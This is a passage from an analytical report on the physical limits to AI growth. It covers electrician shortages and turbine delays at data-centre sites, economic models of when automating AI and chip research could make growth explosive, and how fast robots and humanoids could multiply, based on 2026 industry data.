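That could change if AI needed most of the country's electricians. Lehane writes that OpenAI's building plans for the next five years will require an estimated 20% of the existing workforce in trades such as "specialized electricians and mechanics". OpenAI commissioned the analysis and used it to ask for public spending on training. It didn't explain the method, and a fifth of specialised electricians could be far fewer people than a fifth of all electricians. GBCA's *OpenAI Partners with Building Trades to Support AI Infrastructure Growth* instead gives the estimate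 as 20% more tradespeople than currently exist. A company could meet the need Lehane describes by hiring from other projects, but GBCA's version would require new workers.

Even on Lehane's wording, five companies with plans as large as OpenAI's would need everyone in those trades. Long before that, AI companies would be competing for workers mainly with one another, and raising wages would no longer attract many more.

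### Are AI sites late?

*Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports a February 2026 estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that developers would delay or cancel 30–50% of the 140 data centres they planned to finish that year. Sightline blamed limited power, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. Electrical Contractor quotes a similar estimate from Bloomberg, possibly based on the same data, and names the turbine shortage as a leading cause. It adds that only 5 GW of the 12–16 GW planned for 2026 was under construction.

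Satellite images give a more direct view of individual sites. In April, the analytics firm SynMax found signs of possible delay at about 40% of the sites due in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*. At a 10-building campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, crews had cleared six plots, but only one showed further work. The whole campus was due in the second half of 2026, but SynMax thought even the first building would probably slip to 2027. The companies denied that their projects were late. In June, Epoch AI projected that the site's first computing capacity would arrive in January 2027, which agrees with SynMax's estimate.

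Contractors put more weight on labour than Sightline does. In the contractors' survey, the most common difficulty among firms that build data centres was finding workers or subcontractors. Among construction firms of all kinds, 42% said worker shortages had delayed projects, compared with 29% for electrical equipment. These answers don't necessarily contradict Sightline's, because a developer who can't get power may never hire a contractor. The contractors who answered had mostly worked on sites that were going ahead, where finding workers is the next problem. None of these sources measures how many months each shortage adds to a project.

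The largest sites have still been built quickly, going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for a wider group of large American sites. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for four of the largest sites, in H100 equivalents.

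| Site | Latest date with no capacity | First capacity | Capacity in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle, Indiana | May 2025 | 300,000 in June 2025 | 690,000 |
| OpenAI, Abilene, Texas | June 2025 | 130,000 in September 2025 | 510,000 |
| SpaceX, Colossus 2, Tennessee | September 2025 | 280,000 in October 2025 | 560,000 |
| Meta, Prometheus, Ohio | September 2025 | 92,000 in October 2025 | 760,000 |

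The dates could be wrong by some months. Epoch AI works from permits, company statements and satellite images, and usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after it gets a roof, unless the cooling or power equipment is visibly missing. But errors of that size wouldn't change the trend. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for electrical power every ten months. Better chips account for the difference.

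Shortages of workers rarely stop these projects because developers can afford to raise wages. A gigawatt of capacity costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. If labour makes up a third of the other $14 billion, paying everyone 32% more adds about $1.5 billion, or 3% of the total. If the hardware loses its value over five years, leaving it idle costs $500 million a month, so the higher wages pay for themselves if they get the site open three months sooner. A housebuilder gains much less from finishing early and can't match those wages.

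However, the record sites don't represent the industry. They belong to some of the richest companies in the world, which can outbid smaller developers and housebuilders. If smaller sites open late, the total supply of compute grows more slowly even while the record keeps rising, which would probably slow AI progress. A site that opened in 2026 may also have secured its power equipment before the queues reached their present length, so the turbine shortage could most affect sites planned for 2028 to 2031.

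### Ways to build sooner

Developers who can't wait for a large new turbine are using smaller or second-hand generators instead. Crusoe, the company developing the Abilene campus, ordered 13 turbines based on jet engines in April 2026, with a combined capacity of 650 megawatts. American data centres have ordered about 3 gigawatts of gas-engine generators from the Finnish firm Wärtsilä since spring 2025. Some developers use more than 100 small turbines at a single site, Reuters reports, and others buy second-hand machines.

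Smaller and second-hand turbines save time but have limits. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute wrote in March 2026 that large turbines took more than five years to arrive. The Vanguard USA quotes him as saying smaller ones took 18 to 36 months. By November, a dealer told Reuters that new 14.5 MW turbines took five years, so waits for small turbines may be approaching those for large ones. Second-hand turbines can have unclear repair histories, and there are too few to cover much of the shortage. A hundred small turbines probably also take more labour to connect and maintain than two or three large ones.

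Changing the rules for grid connections can be quicker than installing any new equipment. Texas lets some projects connect before the grid upgrades they need are complete, as long as they cut back when the grid is close to its limit. Lehane wants other grid operators to do the same for data centres. This approach uses existing power stations and lines, so it needs little extra construction work, but it can't supply more electricity than the grid has to spare.

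Prefabrication moves some of the work from the building site to a factory. Giga Energy's *How Giga Builds AI-Ready Data Centers* describes switchboards, power distribution units and cooling systems that the company builds and tests together before shipping. Electricians on site have fewer connections to make, and the factory can be in a town where electricians are easier to find. Giga Energy is advertising its own products and gives no figure for the labour saved. Meta went further in Ohio, where it put chips in five tents. It expected to finish the tents within a year, and a satellite image showed all of them standing well before then.

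An electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four years, but someone who starts in December 2026 will probably finish a year or two before a large turbine ordered the same day arrives. Apprentices do useful work while they learn, but experienced electricians have to supervise them. Meta offers a four-week course instead. Unions argue that apprenticeships produce more well-rounded workers, according to Business Report's summary of reporting by *The New York Times*. Four weeks might be enough to learn to pull cable or mount racks, but hardly enough to learn to commission high-voltage switchgear.

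Google, Meta and the investment company BlackRock are among those spending hundreds of millions of dollars on apprenticeships, colleges and other training. This training has to replace the workers who retire before it can enlarge the workforce. TechSpot reports that about 20,000 electricians leave the trade in the United States each year, and that one in three electricians is between 50 and 70. Texas, which has about 71,000 electricians, has made it easier for those licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there. The change can help Abilene within months, but it leaves the other states with fewer electricians.

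AI has so far been more useful in the office than on the building site. In the contractors' survey, about two thirds of firms expected it to have the greatest impact on preparing bids and reviewing documents, and 62% named scheduling and planning. Better scheduling could save some labour, for instance by keeping electricians from arriving before their equipment does, but they would still have to do the wiring.

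### Building a site and running it

Running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one. The permanent staff replace failed servers, maintain the cooling and electrical equipment, and guard the site. The labour shortage therefore mostly affects new compute, while existing sites can keep running with relatively small crews.

These crews don't appear to grow in proportion to computing power. Data centre employment was due to reach 650,000 in 2026, 30% more than in 2023, according to *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds* (Kalser, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would have risen about 36-fold over the same period. The comparison is loose because the job figure also covers data centres that do no AI work. But much of the growth in compute comes from packing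 more powerful chips into each building, and a technician can replace a powerful server about as quickly as a weak one.

Builders and operators still compete for some of the same skills, especially in the power industry. Many gas turbines that started running around 2000 now need major overhauls, which depend on the same suppliers and specialists as new turbines. If those specialists spend more time on new turbines for data centres, older turbines may wait longer for repairs, and the grid could lose some of the power that existing data centres use.

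## How much work must be automated before growth feeds on itself?

Growth could start to feed on itself once AI does 13% of the work across the whole economy, or 20% of the research that goes into better chips, according to a growth model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* Other economists think the tasks left to people would hold growth back for decades.

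In the model, an economy that produces more can spend the extra output on more machines, but it doesn't get more workers. A chip company whose sales double can hire more engineers only by taking them from other employers or waiting for students to graduate. If AI does the engineers' work, the company can buy chips to run more AI engineers, and the better chips they design can run still more. Each task that moves from people to machines therefore adds a feedback loop.

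Growth once fed on itself through population. In farming societies, more food allowed more people to survive, and they grew more food and had more ideas about how to grow it. World population was 200 million in year 0 and took about 1,100 years to double, according to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). The doubling that began in 1900 took 60 years. In rich countries, higher output no longer leads to larger families, so growth would now have to feed on itself through machines.

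### The condition

Growth is explosive if the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the model, that happens when:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of one kind of work that AI does in place of people. The subscripts stand for producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and all other research (A), which raises productivity in general. Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When a technology improves by 1%, research effort has to grow by β% to keep it improving at the same rate. α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as buildings and equipment, so labour's share is 1 − α, or about 0.6.

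| Kind of work | β | Contribution to the sum if AI does all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services, including chips | – | 1 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| Other research | 3.1 | 0.54 |

Labour's share appears in the last term because higher productivity leads to more investment in buildings and equipment, which raises output again. With a labour share of 0.6, a 1% rise in general productivity eventually increases output by 1% ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7%.

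Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1%. If AI does all software research, software research effort also grows by 1%. This eventually makes software 1% more efficient, so the same chips can run 1% more AI workers. If AI does a fifth of hardware research, hardware research effort grows by only 0.2%, but with β_H at 0.2 that still makes chips 1% better. AI's work in production and other research raises output, which buys more chips. If all these gains together add more than 1% to the AI workforce, each round of growth is bigger than the last and growth accelerates. If they add less, the rounds shrink, and long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows.

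Growth feeds on itself when the contributions in the table add up to more than 1. If AI does the same share of every kind of work, they add up to 7.54 times that share, so the share must exceed 1 ÷ 7.54, or 13%. If AI works only on software and hardware research, the multiple is 6 and the threshold is 17%. With hardware research alone, the multiple is 5 and the threshold is 20%. If AI works only on software research, it has to do all of it just to reach the threshold, and other research can't reach it alone.

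Tasks where AI helps a person don't count towards these shares. Claude led 26% of the work at Anthropic in August 2026, but people still approved the results. Even if AI did 26% of software research with no help, that would add only 0.26 to the sum.

### An explosion within six years

In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else. The sum is 0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 1.33, with software research supplying three quarters of it and hardware research most of the rest. Output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. Real output can't become infinite, so the result means growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

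In this simulation, people still do 95% of the work of producing chips and everything else in the economy. If the simulation is right, AI's dependence on fab technicians and electricians would not prevent explosive growth.

However, explosive growth may still be many decades away after the threshold is crossed if the feedback is only just strong enough, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review article that sets out the same model. The condition also leaves out how long things take to build. Waiting three years for a fab or until 2032 for a turbine doesn't change any term in the sum, but it makes each round of the loop longer. Extra output in 2027 can't buy lithography machines that ASML has no capacity to make. The six-year figure probably applies to an economy in which suppliers can keep up with whatever AI companies want to spend.

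### How much depends on Moore's law

Hardware research supplies about two thirds of the sum in the 13% case, so the low value of β_H matters a lot. This value comes from the history of Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip efficiency over several decades. Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) note in their review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that the semiconductor research workforce grew only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency. This ratio measures the return to chip research only if the industry did not benefit from progress elsewhere. It almost certainly did, for example from advances in optics and chemistry, so the true return is probably lower.

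Forethought also corrects for the equipment and materials used in hardware research. It assumes that human thinking makes up only about 60% of the inputs, which would reduce the 5 in the table to 3. Further progress may also be harder than past progress, since some experts think the current kind of chip is approaching its physical limits. The next table shows how the thresholds change as hardware research contributes less.

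| Contribution of hardware research if AI does all of it | Threshold for hardware research alone | Threshold for software and hardware research | Threshold for all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Davidson and colleagues) | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 28% |

The threshold for the whole economy stays below a third even in the last row, but automating a modest share of hardware research alone would no longer be enough to set off an explosion.

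The six-year simulation depends more on software than on hardware. If fully automating hardware research contributed 1 instead of 5, the sum would still be 1.13. The model sets the return to software research at 1, but Davidson and Houlden's earlier range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, the sum falls to 0.73 and growth does not explode. Explosive growth requires a return of at least about 0.67, which is well inside that range.

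### The weak-links argument

The baseline model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, the borderline case of the CES formula, in which enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. Many economists think the true elasticity is lower and compare the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to this assumption.

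Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published an influential version of the argument in 2019. Like Tadepalli's model of AI research, theirs divides work into essential tasks, and workers concentrate on those that machines can't do yet. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is steady rather than explosive, as Trammell and Korinek explain. Aghion and his co-authors accept that growth could explode if AI did every task in both production and research.

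Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In the main example, the elasticity is 0.5 and machines account for a third of research spending. If those machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do just half of those tasks, and the rest still needed equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, research would go only 1.44 times as fast.

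Having AI take over more human tasks speeds up research much more than improving it at the tasks it already does. If infinitely good AI also did a quarter of the tasks that people do now, research could go up to 4 times as fast. If it did 90% of them, research could go up to 225 times as fast. However intelligent AI is, it can't make research ten times as fast until it does about half of those tasks. At 60%, machines would have to be 100 times as productive as now to reach that speed, and at 80% only 10 times. Jones expects superintelligence to help enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in particle physics, where much of the work is experiment.

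Jones takes the elasticity of 0.5 from a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But the study compared research teams made up of different people, so it may be weak evidence about what happens when machines replace some of them. Jones also offers the more intuitive evidence that computers can do in a minute statistical work that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

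Fields that improve slowly could hold back growth in a second way, because the economy needs progress in many kinds of product at once. Much better chips would add little to economic output if construction and health care hardly improved. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

### Decades instead of years

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) uses an even lower elasticity, 0.3, for the economy as a whole. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If AI made it infinitely productive and nothing else changed, GDP would rise by less than 1%. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which the paper takes to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by a little under a fifth. These results are sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5, infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise GDP by half, and at 0.75 it would more than triple GDP.

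The history of computers supports a low figure. Chips have improved enormously since 2000, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which AI automates research and production together, using two rates of improvement for machines. At the rate typical of American business since 1950, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite just before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If people always have to do 5% of the tasks, even infinitely productive machines on the other 95% would raise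 output only about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at their work.

Growth can take decades to explode even when feedback is above the threshold. Jones and Tonetti use their own measure of feedback, which also has to exceed one for growth to explode. In the computer-industry simulation it is about 2, but the explosion still takes some 40 years, because output depends on slowly improving workers until machines can do the last tasks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones similarly argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

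The data behind these simulations are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call "heroic". Its estimates imply that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

They also assume that automation starts at a pace based on the past. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) rejects this and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in what it describes as Jones's fastest scenario. The main reason is that the blogger expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does.

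### How fast is fast enough?

Davidson and colleagues accept that extra AI workers achieve less and less as they become plentiful, because the tasks that only people can do become bottlenecks. This weakens the feedback, even if it was strong at first. But they argue that AI can make up for this by taking over new tasks fast enough.

A simple calculation shows roughly how fast that would have to be. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research, just enough to reach the threshold in the baseline model. Suppose also that the number of human researchers stays the same and the elasticity is Benjamin Jones's 0.5. The table shows how research effort, which starts at 1, changes as the AI workforce grows.

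| Growth in AI workforce | Research effort in the baseline model | Research effort with bottlenecks, if AI stays at 20% of tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to match the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 1.22 | 32% |
| 100-fold | 2.5 | 1.25 | 44% |
| 1,000-fold | 4.0 | 1.25 | 55% |

If AI keeps doing only 20% of the tasks, research effort and the feedback soon stop growing. To keep up with the baseline, AI has to take over roughly another eighth of the tasks each time its workforce grows tenfold.

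The total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so an AI workforce growing at the same rate would increase tenfold in about two years. The share of hardware research that people do would then have to shrink by 8–11% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the share of tasks left to people has shrunk by about 4% a year in the computer industry and 2% in American business as a whole. Automation would therefore have to be two or three times as fast as it has been in the computer industry, and faster still if better software let each chip run more AI workers.

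For desk work, it seems well within reach for the human-only share to shrink by 8–11% a year. Tadepalli estimates that this share has been shrinking much faster in software research, and chip designers already hand over whole stages of their work to AI, as Google did with AlphaChip. The physical part of hardware research is more doubtful, because people still have to service the machines that make test wafers, and nobody has shown that AI can take over that work at the same rate. The weak-links argument is therefore much stronger for the chip loops than for software.

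### Why chip production may be the surest loop

Forethought roughly estimates the odds of acceleration at 50% for the software loop, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds assume that AI already does all the work in the loop, so they don't show how hard it is to reach full automation. They also leave out deliberate limits such as regulation.

Forethought compares the software and chip technology feedback loops by estimating how many times output doubles when total input doubles. For software, its estimate is about one, which makes the odds that growth feeds on itself about even. For chip technology, it starts from a historical figure of about 5. It cuts this to 3 to count only human thinking, then doubles it because developers can train more capable models on better chips. It then lowers the result to about 4 because ideas will get harder to find, and makes a further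 allowance for physical limits. Each step is a rough guess, but the estimate would have to be far too high for the true figure to be below one.

Chip production gets the highest odds, even though its return is probably only a little above one, because this loop needs hardly any new ideas. If robots can do all the work of building fabs and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then pushes the return above one. Scarce raw materials could lower the return, but in the past new technology has more than made up for scarcity.

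The loops also reinforce one another. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops. If the odds were independent, the chance of at least one loop accelerating by itself would be about 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Forethought's figures are lower because the same problem could weaken several loops at once, for instance if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research.

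Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that if machines can replace people in all production, output depends only on the number of machines and how many new ones each can build in a year. Growth is then exponential even if technology doesn't improve, and it accelerates if the machines keep improving. In Davidson and colleagues' condition, fully automated production contributes exactly 1, so any amount of automated research pushes the sum above the threshold.

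Limited natural resources could slow growth, but Trammell and Korinek don't expect this to happen soon. Resources account for less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to Earth. Even if land and other resources kept a 5% share of income and technology improved no faster than before, fully automating production would make long-run growth more than ten times as fast.

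Automating only research has less certain effects. Across the economy, research effort has had to grow about three times as fast as productivity. At that ratio, automated research would not sustain even exponential growth with a constant population, though it could still produce a large burst of growth. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, NVIDIA's chips in early 2026 could have run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months.

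Returns in semiconductors and software have been much higher than in the rest of the economy, so AI research could be an exception. But it might need information that only real economic activity produces, such as what engineers learn from running a new factory. In that case, adding virtual researchers would achieve little until there were more factories.

Trammell and Korinek write that if the returns are too low, growth will in the very long run need "a growing supply of hands to build these chips". Robots could do this work, and a burst of automated research, even if brief, could last long enough to design them.

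## Could AI-directed workers or robots expand production quickly?

AI could raise physical output before there are useful robots, by telling people what to do and how to do it better. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect production to grow in three stages. At first, people work under AI direction. Robots then take over all physical work, including making more robots. Eventually, microscopic machines do most of the building. They call their work a rough research note and have limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

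Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to start after the intelligence explosion and to be slower than it. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies straight away, but a company that has designed a perfect robot will need years to make millions. They also guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

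### A tenfold gain from better instructions?

Workers directed by AI would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. The AI would watch them work, advise each of them in real time and adjust the plan for the whole site. It might tell a new electrician which cable to connect next, and warn another crew that its next room won't be ready until Thursday.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed workers could increase physical output about tenfold. In their calculation, better workers double output, better-run firms triple it, and people moving from desk jobs to manual ones double it again. This gives a twelvefold increase, which they round down. The table compares their figures with a more cautious set chosen only for illustration.

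| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Cautious figure | Assumption behind the cautious figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.5 | Workers gain the least that the cited range allows |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 | Half the gap between firms comes from equipment |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.5 | The new workers get no extra equipment |
| Total | About 10 | About 4 | |

The figure for workers comes from studies of people doing the same job at the same firm. In those studies, workers three standard deviations above average, or about one in 740 if output follows a bell curve, produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker. The gap may be wider, because another study that Davidson and Hadshar cite measured output in dollars and found that workers at that level produced 25 times as much as the typical worker.

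It is more doubtful whether instructions could turn an average worker into one of the best. AI can pass on knowledge, but not strength, stamina or the skill that comes only with practice. Many factory workers also can't go faster than the machines they work with.

Top firms are about three times as productive as the average, partly because they have better equipment. Davidson and Hadshar roughly correct for this by assuming that AI lifts the average firm by two standard deviations instead of three. If equipment accounts for half the gap in proportional terms, better management alone would multiply output by the square root of three, or about 1.7. Experiments with management advice have produced smaller gains. When the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile firms several months of free consulting, productivity rose by 17% in the first year. AI would give advice every day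 and could draw on far more knowledge than a consultant, but it would need to produce a much larger gain than this to triple productivity.

The gains from workers and firms also overlap, because some firms do well partly by hiring and training good workers. If the whole gain from better workers is already included in the gap between firms, the two together raise output threefold rather than sixfold.

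The last doubling requires at least as many willing office workers as there are manual workers. A rich country might have enough, but the world has far more manual workers than office workers. Some people who lost desk jobs would retire, live on savings or benefits, or refuse to move to where the building sites are. The new workers would also need tools and machines. If labour's share of income is 0.6, twice as many workers with the same equipment produce only about 1.5 times as much.

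The chip and power industries might get extra workers more easily than the economy as a whole, because they can hire from other industries. Data centre builders already do this by paying more. But fabs have a greater shortage of equipment than of technicians, so even a tenfold gain across the economy wouldn't produce ten times as many chips.

Davidson and Hadshar infer their tenfold figure from differences between existing workers and firms, not from trials of AI guidance. Some companies already record people at work in the detail such guidance would need, but they do it to train robots. Asimov, a San Francisco startup, pays people to wear sensors while they work, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The same recordings could help AI learn to advise people.

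### How fast could robots make more robots?

AI can raise output by directing human workers only until they are working as well as people can, a limit that doesn't apply to robots that build more robots. The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, even with today's physical technology, the number of robots could double in about a year if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies.

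One calculation by Davidson and Hadshar compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of buildings and equipment they used. If everything they made were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could make this two to four times as fast, so doubling would take a year or less. But factories also depend on mines, power stations and railways, which usually need more capital for each dollar of output and would have to grow as well.

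The other calculation estimates how long a robot would take to pay for a copy of itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a highly productive person might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for a copy in five months. But a new factory takes one to two years to build, and building faster costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would do the thinking that manufacturers now pay people for.

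The paper gives a first doubling time of about a year in the main text, but concludes in the appendix that it would probably be "a few years". The longer time fits past growth better, because the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high.

Later doublings could be faster, because manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. If robots come to take half as much work to make, the same workforce of robots can build twice as many in a year. Davidson and Hadshar use data from other industries to guess how quickly robot production would improve. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

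Going from 10,000 robots to 10 million is a 1,000-fold increase, which takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). The table shows how many years that would take.

| First doubling time | Growth rate never rises | Growth rate doubles after every 5 doublings | After every 3 | After every 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 60 | 45 | 32 | 12 |
| 2 years | 20 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 1 year | 10 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 2 |

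In the 5.4-year case, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, the next three take three months each, and the last takes about six weeks.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that robots can get cheaper for long. Electronics became cheaper largely by shrinking, but a machine that lifts real loads can't shrink much. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that the price might eventually fall by a factor of four. In Davidson and Hadshar's model, this would limit the growth rate to four times its starting value. The 5.4-year case would take only about six weeks longer, but after that the stock could never double in less than three months.

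Recent prices suggest that a factor of four is too low. Hindustan Times reports that the equivalent of a humanoid robot that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs about $50,000. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, though a shift towards smaller models may explain part of that. Early savings from mass production may also be easier to achieve than later ones.

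### Humanoid robots in late 2026

The number of humanoid robots is already growing faster than most of these scenarios assume, because people build them and there were few to begin with. Estimates of shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two.

The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expected over 50,000 for the full year (The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026)). Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body said China alone had shipped over 40,000, or 97% of the world total.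 These sources may define humanoid robots differently.

Smart Analytics Global expects annual robot shipments to rise from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, or about 70% a year. If that rate continued, the total shipped from 2026 onwards would pass 10 million in about 2034, including any robots that had since worn out. This is slower than the 5.4-year case in the table, but the forecast doesn't assume that robots build one another.

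Tesla's plans are much more ambitious. In October 2026 it announced that it had started making its Optimus robot in Fremont, California, on a line that could eventually produce a million a year. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said it would take at least a year to reach 20,000 a week. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) notes that Tesla hasn't said how many it has made.

Musk promised 10,000 Optimus robots for 2025, but Tesla had only several hundred in January 2026, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). The robot has about 10,000 unique parts. In a call transcript published by AllMind, Musk said that a new car can use wheels and windows from existing suppliers, while Optimus had no supply chain. Limited supplies of rare-earth magnets from China are another obstacle, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных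 роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

A manager at the German parts maker Schaeffler said the robot industry can't make hundreds of thousands of humanoids with its present methods and needs standard gears and motors (머니투데이's *연구실 나와 돈 벌 시간"… 로봇, 산업화 열쇠는 '대량생산'* (2026)). Building robots to replace human workers will therefore first take a lot of human work. Robots also need chips, so a large robot industry would compete with data centres for fab capacity.

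### What robots can do without help

Most of the robots shipped so far don't do the kind of work that AI development depends on. Counterpoint says more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, but Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%. The two figures are compatible only if "commercial" includes a lot of entertainment. An ninh Thủ đô reports that few of the robots do economically useful work yet.

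Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) rates what robots of any shape can do without a human operator. Four of its industrial tasks illustrate the range.

| Task | Epoch AI's rating | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up items of different weight and fragility | In commercial use | Warehouse robots succeed over 99% of the time, some at close to human speed |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | A humanoid was about 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
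| Connecting cables inside a PC case | Severe limits even in the lab | Robots can plug cables into exposed ports, but none has tried the whole task |
| Assembling flat-pack furniture | Early research | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |

Connecting cables inside a PC is probably the closest of these to the work of a data centre technician, who also has to reach into cramped spaces. The most encouraging example is at CATL, a Chinese battery maker, where humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs. CATL claims they match human speed and succeed 99% of the time, but they work at a fixed place on a production line, which is much easier than moving between racks of different equipment.

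Construction robots are further behind. Most do a single step, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying. A factory can arrange its floor to suit a robot, but a building site changes every day. Epoch AI considers the main obstacle to wider use to be robots' inability to cope with new places and objects. Speed matters less, because a robot can work 20 hours a day.

Robots are improving quickly at repetitive factory tasks. In March 2026, a humanoid robot at the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi succeeded in 90.2% of attempts to feed special nuts to a production line. By July it succeeded in 98%, compared with about 99% for people (Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026)). If each attempt still takes 76 seconds, as it did in March, the robot would fail nearly eight times in an eight-hour shift of about 379 attempts, and a person about four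 times. Xiaomi didn't say how often people had to step in. On two newer tasks, the robot succeeded 90% of the time.

An executive at Amazon Robotics said that a company that wants to install hundreds of robots needs a success rate above 99%, and that 90% is useless (머니투데이's *로봇 춤 넘어 진짜 '공장 직원' 됐다…현장서 본 패러다임 대전환* (2026)). Even at 99%, a thousand robots that each made 379 attempts per shift would fail 3,790 times. If a person needed five minutes to fix each failure, the fixes would take about 316 hours per shift, or the work of about 40 people. The robots would save a lot of labour but would still depend on people.

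Production also depends on how many hours a day robots can work. At BMW's factory in South Carolina, a humanoid from the American company Figure loaded 90,000 metal parts in 1,250 hours, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. The trial lasted 11 months, so the robot averaged less than four hours of work a day, and it did the same task throughout. Davidson and Hadshar's five-month payback assumes 24 hours a day. BMW may have chosen the shorter hours for reasons unrelated to the robot's endurance, but overheating can force robots to rest. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, works for 5 to 15 minutes before a 10-minute break, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026). At that rate, it could work at most a little over 14 hours a day.

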